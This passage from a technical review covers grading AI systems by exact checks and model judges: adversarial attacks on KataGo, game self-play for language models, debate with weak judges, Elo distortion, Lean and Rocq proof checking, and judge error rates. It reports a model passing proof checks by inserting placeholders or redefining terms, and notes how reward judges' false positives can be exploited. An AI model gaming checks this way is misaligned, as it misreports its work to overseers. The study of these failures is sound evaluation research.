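In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training evidently stopped short of that, although every game had a correct result. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. In one defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of games against KataGo at a strong setting. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is responsible, because a player that only faces its equal gains little from exploring positions that neither would choose.

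Wang and colleagues also trained an adversary that won by exploiting the scoring rule. Computer Go programs commonly use a rule under which a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo had trained under this rule, so these were real losses, scored correctly.

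### Language models that learn from games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to language models in the hope that playing games will improve their reasoning on other tasks. It uses three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation in which two players trade resources they value differently. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The game program gives +1 to the winner, −1 to the loser and 0 to both for a draw.

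One side may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first. The training program therefore keeps a running average result $b$ for each game and role, and subtracts it from the reward $R$:

$$A = R - b$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, subtracting each player's average from the +1 for a win gives the first player +0.7 and the second +1.3. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

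Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in training. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
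| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Self-play may therefore mostly bring out habits that other training also brings out, such as working through a problem step by step.

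Even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's maths score, so comparing opponents is an important control. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help. Training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the policy's win rate against that model from 0% to 62.5% but helped less than self-play. These results suggest that an improving opponent matters, at least for these small models.

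The benchmarks' answer keys and checkers have the kinds of error described earlier, so the measured transfer is not exact even though the game's reward is. Part of the explanation for the transfer also depends on a model judge. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, it labelled 72% of games and 71% of solutions as using case-by-case analysis, but 78% of games and only 28% of solutions as using expected-value calculations. These labels suggest which kinds of reasoning the models carried over from the games, but don't establish that this reasoning caused the higher scores.

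### Adding a judge to the game's result

A player can win a game with poor reasoning, and SPIRAL rewards that win like any other. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in SPIRAL's three games and combined its grades with the result:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Here $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts during the game. The reward therefore depends partly on a judge's opinion. If a player loses with $A=-1$ but GPT-4 grades its reasoning $\varphi=0$ and $\psi=1$, the total reward is +0.2, so training reinforces the losing play.

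Trained with the judge, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 76% on a set of 500 competition problems and 60% on AMC 2023, another maths competition. It scored about 71% and 45% when Feng and colleagues trained it with SPIRAL, and 50% on AMC 2023 before self-play. But the original SPIRAL paper reported 78.2% and 61.6% for the same model and games, slightly higher than the scores with the judge. The judge's apparent benefit may therefore come from a weak re-run of SPIRAL, though the two papers may also have tested their models differently. The judge method's fourfold gain on AIME 2025, from 3.3% to 13.3%, matches a rise from one to four correct answers out of 30.

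### More games and stronger controls

SPIRAL's three games are small, and a model can run out of things to learn from them. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, for example, and a model learns nothing from a game that always ends in a draw. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that draws rose from 7% to 25% of games when Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on those three. The paper's method, GameSmith, uses a language model to invent new games, and it added 26 to the original three.

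When a language model writes a game, its code can pick the wrong winner. Li and colleagues therefore kept the code that assigns rewards fixed and let GPT-5 write only the parts specific to each game. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote its own version from the same description, and they rejected any game on which the two versions disagreed. To test this procedure, they planted 30 faults in the three original games. When they reversed the winner, only the comparison with the second version caught the fault. Every other test passed because the rewards still summed to zero and every game still ended properly.

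Two programs can contain the same misreading of a game's description, so the researchers also checked ten games by hand. Eight matched their descriptions exactly. In one of the others, the program rounded the players' scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. The players saw the rounded scores during the game, so the reward was at least consistent with what they saw.

Training had two stages. The policy first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, and then trained by self-play. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks:

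| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, GameSmith games without the written reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, ordinary maths and logic problems | 60.8 |
| Imitation, GameSmith games | 62.5 |
| Imitation and self-play, SPIRAL's three games | 62.5 |
| Imitation and self-play, GameSmith games | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model, and self-play on the GameSmith games added 2.4 points. Across the four models tested, the gain from self-play ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. These figures may slightly overstate the gain, because Li and colleagues chose among several saved versions of each self-play run but always used the final version of an imitation run.

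The most informative control used ordinary problems with the same teacher, answer format and amount of text. It came within 1.7 points of imitation on GameSmith games. For Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models, ordinary problems were 5.8 points better than games. The benefit of games therefore seems modest, though they need no answer key and the program can generate any number of them.

The answer format may explain some of the gain over the untrained model. In training, the policy puts each move in a box, and the benchmark checkers look for the final answer in a box. The version trained without written reasoning answered immediately and did far worse, so boxing alone is not enough to produce the gain. But this comparison doesn't measure how many points the untrained model lost because the checker could not find its answers.

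Self-play also improved the policy's play only slightly. On 54 game versions it had not trained on, the policy won 39.7% of short matches against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5% afterwards.

### Debate with a judge

Many questions cannot be settled by rules. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for a limited judge to supervise stronger models. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an able opponent is looking for its flaws.

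A debater's win rate does not measure how often the judge is right. Suppose a debater argues for the correct answer in 50 debates and for a wrong one in 50 others, and wins 70 in total. If it wins all 50 with the correct answer and 20 with the wrong one, the judge was right 80 times. If it wins 20 with the correct answer and all 50 with the wrong one, the judge was right 20 times. Measuring the judge's accuracy therefore requires questions with known answers.

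In self-play, random errors in the judge's verdicts would only weaken the reward for arguing well. But if the judge prefers confident speeches, both copies of the debater can learn to sound confident. Their win rates will stay near one half throughout, so the reward would not show that the debates had become less informative.

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text a question was about. The debaters could quote the text, so some of the benefit came from supplying evidence, and the benefit shrank when the judge could read the text too. Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on maths, code, logic and images, and found that debate brought smaller gains over *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its answer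 without an opponent.

Also in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by self-play on a reading task. Model judges answered questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy, which suggests that having an opponent helped make true answers more persuasive than false ones.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

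Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers, which it would need to do for the labels to serve as rewards. They used 976 programming problems with tests and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The strong model plays two roles. As the *proposer*, it solves the problem and defends its solution. As the *critic*, it says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike in some earlier experiments, neither debater has to defend something it considers false.

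They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which treats recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones as equally important. For each class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The invented judge in the first section has an $F_1$ of 0.89 for correct answers and 0.82 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.85. Like Youden's J, this measure exposes a judge that accepts everything.

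The table compares debate with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
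| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

(The changes of −0.2 and +1.4 are small enough to be chance.)

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. This is useful when the judge's verdict serves as a reward, because false positives are the errors that a policy can learn to exploit. A lone consultant made judges more willing to agree whether or not the solution was right, while a critic could point to a specific input that made the program fail.

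Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's argument. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment doesn't show how much each one matters. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt, as the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

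In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so further rounds of argument made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from one independent review of the solution, which takes less compute than a debate.

The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could apparently have used the critic's verdict directly and got labels of about the same quality. A separate judge might still be worthwhile if training rewarded the critic for winning, because the critic's claims would then need checking. But Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels, so their judges never evaluated answers from a policy that had learned to deceive them.

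### Elo ratings and wrong verdicts

Self-play and debate both produce wins and losses, and developers often summarise these as *Elo ratings*, a system from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If player A's rating is $d$ points higher than B's, A's expected share of wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points higher should win 10 games in 11, or 90.9%. To estimate a gap from results, the formula runs in reverse:

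$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Now suppose a judge decides the games and names the wrong winner 20% of the time at random. The stronger player gets credit for 80% of its real wins and for 20% of its real losses:

$$q = 0.8 \times 0.909 + 0.2 \times 0.091 = 0.745$$

Putting 0.745 into the second formula gives a gap of about 187 points, less than half the true gap. Even a player that wins every game gets credit for only 80% of them, so the measured gap between two players who meet directly cannot exceed about 241 points, except by chance.

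| True gap | Apparent gap with 20% random errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59 |
| 200 | 112 |
| 400 | 187 |
| 800 | 234 |

Small gaps shrink to about 60% of their size, and large ones shrink much more. A player that went from 400 to 800 points ahead would appear to gain 47 points. Enough games will still rank the players in the right order, as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time.

A rating gap added up across a chain of opponents can exceed the limit. If A is 400 points better than B and B is 400 better than C, the judge's verdicts put A 187 points above B and B 187 above C, which places A 374 points above C. If A and C played each other, the verdicts would put them only 234 points apart. The ratings therefore depend on which players met, even after a very large number of games.

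A systematic bias can also put players in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gives 20% of player A's real wins to player B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, but never makes the opposite mistake. If the two are equally good, A gets credit for 40% of the games and appears 70 Elo points worse. A would have to be 89 points better than B to look equal. The bias can also inflate a real gap. If B is 400 points better, it will appear 442 points better. Playing more games would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

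Elo ratings have limits even when every result is exact. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish without losing a game, counting each draw as half a win, but that score corresponds to a gap of only 100 Elo points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the scale in chess.

A single rating also can't describe players whose results depend on the opponent. Winning 97% of games against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, so it should easily beat any amateur, but it loses to amateurs. In a milder case from the SPIRAL experiments, three models, each trained on one game, all won about 98% of their games of Pig, a dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ratings based on games against such a weak opponent would have been nearly identical, but when the three models played one another, the one trained on negotiation won 1.1% of its games.

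## Mathematical proofs checked by a program and graded by a model

Mathematical proof is one of the few tasks where researchers can score the same ability with both an exact check and a judge. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but an expert or a model judge has to grade a proof written in ordinary prose.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write each theorem as a formal statement that makes everything explicit, including whether a variable is a whole number or a real number. They usually write the proof as a series of commands called *tactics*, which Lean expands into a complete chain of logical steps. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already checked. Most users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of such theorems.

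The kernel's result is reliable because it depends only on the proof's logic, not on the length, formatting or confident tone that sway model judges. A language model may write thousands of failed proofs before one works, but that one is as sound as a proof by a person. A wrong proof can pass only if the kernel has a bug or the surrounding software lets the model avoid the check.

Models sometimes avoid the check. Proof languages have a placeholder that lets people postpone part of a proof, and a file with a placeholder still compiles, meaning the software processes it without errors. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 244 theorems in Rocq, another proof language. The model proved 198 of them, or 81%. Another 20 files compiled but did not prove the theorem. Of these, 14 used the placeholder and 6 redefined a term, which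 bypassed the original statement. Counting those 20 would have raised the score to 89%.

Stricter evaluations limit which axioms a proof may use, because a model could otherwise add the theorem itself as an axiom. *Numina Fuse* (2026), a study of a tool for writing Lean with AI, counts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond three standard ones and a separate program called comparator accepts it. The software around Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can still have bugs. Until Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0, one bug let a tactic called `apply?` report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that this bug affected at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean.

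### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is rewarded in training when Lean accepts its proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues modelled it on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by self-play, and describe it in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In AlphaProof, the position is what remains to be proved, each move is a Lean tactic, and there is no opponent.

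This training needs far more formal problems than people have written. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searches for a proof or disproof of each statement, and every one that Lean accepts becomes training data for the network that guides the search. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, half of the attempts try to disprove the statement, and the search budget for a problem starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000.

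A bad translation does little harm at this stage. If the Gemini model turns a problem into a different but true statement, a proof of that statement is still valid. If the new statement is false, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it. A wrong entry in an answer key does more harm because it makes the reward wrong.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates many variants of the problem it has to solve, learns from the proofs it finds for them, and keeps trying the original. The table shows the share of past Olympiad problems it solved with different amounts of computing power per problem. (A TPU is Google's chip for AI, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

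| Computing power | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Search and training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Search and training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The third row uses a hundred times as much computing power as the second, as well as a different method. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from training on variants and how much a longer search alone would have achieved.

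In 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result did not depend on automatic translation. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

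Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the four solutions under the contest's rules and gave each full marks. The total of 28 points was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) adds that some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

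General-purpose models have since become strong at writing Lean. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, and 10 of the 23 theorems in the FormalQualBench benchmark.

### Statements that do not match the problem

The kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. A small difference in the translation can change what a model has to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that

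$$(n-1)+1=n$$

This is true for every integer. But if the translator declares $n$ to be a natural number, 0 − 1 gives 0, so the left side is 1 when $n$ is 0. The statement is then false, and no model can prove it.

Other mistakes make a problem easier. A translation may require a proof of an inequality but leave out the question of when the two sides are equal. It may also contain contradictory conditions, which nothing can satisfy, so the theorem is trivially true and the proof may take one line. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example, Problem 124 from a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof.

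Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Across 13 versions, containing about 10,000 problems, the programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the programs could also prove a fault, for example by finding a counterexample. Gupta and Joshi cite both figures as evidence that grading error affects formal proofs too.

Neither figure is an error rate, because many warnings are false alarms and several versions share the same problems. More than half of the proven faults, 208 of 398, are in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. Nearly all of those 208 arise because its files contain axioms or unfinished proofs.

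To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. Two small models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores instead. One benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on scores then partly offset each other.

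### Checking the translation with a model judge

A program can find some faults in a formal statement without reading the original problem, but it will miss most. The tests in *ProofPatch* (2026) look for counterexamples and contradictory conditions. They flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly. Even when the researchers also counted unnecessary conditions as a warning sign, the tests found at most 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but did not match the original problem, which only a comparison with the original text can reveal. People can make this comparison, but many systems leave it to a model judge.

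In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show that a statement that compiles is often not a faithful translation. They had six AI systems translate all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. The most successful was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could read Lean's error messages and try again. It produced at least one statement that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises. But when Claude Opus 4.7 compared the files with the exercises, it rated 51.2% of them faithful and another 38.4% partly faithful.

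Lee and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against experts, so the true share could be higher or lower. At least two coauthors checked each exercise in the dataset they released, which has 430 exercises so far. They found this the most laborious part of the project.

*MAGENTA*, a system by Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), starts from a problem in ordinary language. One model solves it, another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer, and a judge compares this statement with the original problem. If the judge accepts the statement, a third model writes a proof and Lean checks it. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because Lean guarantees the proof of the formal statement, but only the judge checks that the statement matches the original problem.

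They tested the system with and without the judge on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a competition with numerical answers. If $V$ is the share of problems with an accepted proof, and $C$ the share with an accepted proof and the right answer, the share of certificates with a wrong answer is

$$1 - \frac{C}{V}$$

Without the judge, $V$ was 36.7% and $C$ was 20.0%, so 5 of the 11 certificates (45.5%) had a wrong answer. With the judge, the system certified 19 problems, all with correct answers. It probably certified fewer problems without the judge because many unfaithful statements are impossible to prove.

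The judge clearly helped, but 19 certificates are too few to show that it never fails. Even if 15% of such certificates had wrong answers in the long run, a sample of 19 would have no wrong answers about 5% of the time. The test also misses certificates that have the right answer but prove something weaker than the problem asked. This matters more for the system's best-known result, which was solving all six problems of the 2026 IMO with a 7-billion-parameter solver and larger models in the other roles. Olympiad problems ask for proofs as well as answers, so an answer key is less help in catching a statement that doesn't match the problem.

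A faithfulness check can miss a contradiction between a theorem's conditions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem whose Lean version passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language, but a later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's conditions contradicted each other. The project now has a program that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the conditions contradict each other.

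Judges can also raise too many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of fault in 92 translated problems. It found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Too many warnings are safer than too few in a system like *MAGENTA*, where a false alarm leads to another attempt at the translation, while a missed fault can produce a wrong certificate.

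Gupta and Joshi mention another system that translates answers into Lean and proves them before using them as rewards. Its precision is 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Most mathematicians and most models write proofs in prose, and a correct final answer does not guarantee a correct proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) cites earlier evidence that leading models often failed to give a valid argument even when their answer was right. Researchers responded by collecting graded proofs to test judges. These collections include the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of model-written proofs, and IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 candidate solutions to 30 Olympiad-style problems and an expert's grade from 0 to 7 for each solution.

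Grayzel tested three inexpensive open models as judges on IMO-GradingBench. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof. A grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and by that standard the experts had passed 341 proofs and failed 659. The counts below are calculated from Grayzel's published rates.

| Judge | False positives (of 659 bad proofs) | False negatives (of 341 good proofs) | Agreement with experts | Youden's J |
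|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 87.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 84.2% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 80.1% | 0.68 |
| Pass if at least two judges pass it | 107 | 30 | 86.3% | 0.75 |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 45 | 76 | 87.9% | 0.71 |

The three judges have similar values of J but make very different mistakes. Gemma accepted more than a quarter of the bad proofs and rejected almost none of the good ones, while DeepSeek's errors were split evenly between the two kinds. Requiring all three judges to agree cut false positives to 45 but rejected 22% of the good proofs. This may be a sensible trade when the verdicts serve as rewards, since a policy can learn to exploit false positives. But nobody had trained a model against these judges, so the rates are weak evidence of how accurate the judges would be during training.

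Some of the false positives were borderline. The judges could only give grades of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and the expert had given a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 proofs that all three judges wrongly passed. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the judges on 18, so some of the expert grades may be debatable, for example when a proof cites a classical theorem without proving it.

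More expensive judges did no better. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of Claude's cost. A judge that marked every proof as incorrect would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. Cheaper judges probably did as well because they had a reference solution. Grayzel cites a similar study without reference solutions in which cheaper judges were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

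The ranking of the three judges reversed on ProofBench, another benchmark, which has 435 proofs. Gemma went from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst, so a developer who chose a judge by its score on one benchmark could easily have chosen the wrong one for the other. On ProofBench, the unanimous rule accepted only 7 of 341 bad proofs but rejected 39 of 94 good ones.

### Finding the mistake in a long proof

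*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. This figure may not be comparable with the pass-or-fail results above. The public grading prompt for IMO-GradingBench has four grades, so a judge can choose the wrong grade but still be right about whether a proof passes.

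Barkallah and colleagues suspected that judges struggle because they have to consider a whole proof at once. Their method structures the proof like a formal one but keeps it in prose. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of the modules it depends on. The method can repeat this process several times, and it rejects the proof if any run finds a mistake.

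In one Olympiad proof, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. The judge found the mistake when the later step was in its own module, next to the exact result it relied on.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a judge that reads the original proof in one pass. On 200 proofs of competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but theirs raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. A false alarm can make a judge reject a good proof. A judge that misses every mistake in a bad proof will accept it, which is a false positive.

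Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers that their authors had later corrected, containing 109 known errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors, although the new method found more than the ordinary judge. False alarms in these papers are hard to count because a warning may concern a real error that the authors never reported.

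A third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a single run of the new method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Almost the same share of their warnings were correct, at 77% and 76%. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which leaves out the most disputed cases. Even without those cases, the new method missed about a third of the errors, any one of which would stop Lean from accepting the proof.

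### The same model in prose and in Lean

*FATE*, a benchmark by Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of score. One part, FATE-H, has 100 graduate-level algebra problems. Jiang and colleagues gave several models the formal statements and asked for proofs in Lean. Four of the models first wrote a proof in ordinary language, which experts graded on one attempt per problem. Lean checked the formal proofs, and a model got credit for a problem if any of 64 attempts passed.

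| Model | Prose, graded by experts | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% |

Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 was the best at writing proofs in prose and the worst at writing them in Lean. It is a general reasoning model, while the other three were trained specifically to write Lean proofs.

Such a gap can arise because the graders accepted prose proofs with mistakes that Lean would have exposed, or because the model found a correct proof but failed to write it in Lean. Grading error alone could explain DeepSeek-R1's results only if the experts were wrong about all 71 proofs they accepted, which is hardly plausible.

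Jiang and colleagues examined the Lean versions of those 71 proofs. In 70 of them the model had invented or misused theorems from Mathlib, and in 70 it had made mistakes with Lean's syntax or types. None of the 71 departed from the prose argument. Most of the gap is therefore due to the model's difficulty with writing Lean. Some grading error may remain, but we can't tell how much from these results, because the model never produced a working Lean proof to compare with the experts' verdict. If a model judge had graded the prose instead, any leniency would have widened the gap.

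Lean correctly rejected every one of those proofs, so the score of zero is an accurate measure of formal proving, but it greatly understates the model's ability to solve graduate algebra problems.

Scores in Lean have since risen quickly. By February 2026, the agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) had proved 66% of the problems in FATE-H, and the system in *M2F* (2026) had proved 96 of the 100 automatically. Of the other four, *M2F* solved one with some help from an expert and left two unsolved, and the fourth was unsolvable because its statement was faulty. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra had solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they received, with two and a half hours for five problems from FATE-H and its harder companion set. The newer systems use stronger models and more attempts, so their higher scores reflect better mathematics as well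 as better use of Lean.

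## How judge error changes a reported score

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple arithmetic gives the benchmark score that a model of any true accuracy can expect.

### The score formula

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $s$ the judge's sensitivity, and $f$ its false positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, so apart from chance the reported score $R$ has the same form as the average reward in training:

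$$R = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

The invented judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 60 of the 100 answers were correct. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, which matches the table there. Since $s-f$ is Youden's J, the formula can also be written as

$$R = f + J\,a$$

The reported score changes linearly with true accuracy, from $f$ for a model that gets everything wrong to $s$ for a model that gets everything right.

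The lower end of that line can be well above zero. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7. It graded about 85% of the proofs correctly, yet the weaker model would have scored 14.6% with a true accuracy of zero.

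### Where overrating turns into underrating

A judge reports the true accuracy when its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equal in number. Setting $R$ equal to $a$ and solving gives the crossing point:

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}$$

The judge overrates models whose accuracy is below its crossing point and underrates models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as its main example. That judge's crossing point is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%.

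| True accuracy | Reported score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak model's score comes out too high because the model gives many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept and few correct ones that the judge can mistakenly reject. A strong model's score comes out too low for the opposite reason.

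The crossing point depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. A judge that accepts 3% of incorrect answers and rejects 1% of correct ones also has a crossing point of 75%, but the reported score is never off by more than three points.

The crossing point, the true score at which a judge's two kinds of error cancel out, varies widely across judges and tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge wrongly marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and 6.8% of met criteria as unmet on medical rubrics, taking a panel of frontier models as the standard. Its crossing point is about 60%. On science rubrics the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, which moves the crossing point to about 82%, so the judge would overrate most models there. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its crossing point is 5%, so it would underrate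 almost any model worth testing.

### A rule and a judge on MATH-500

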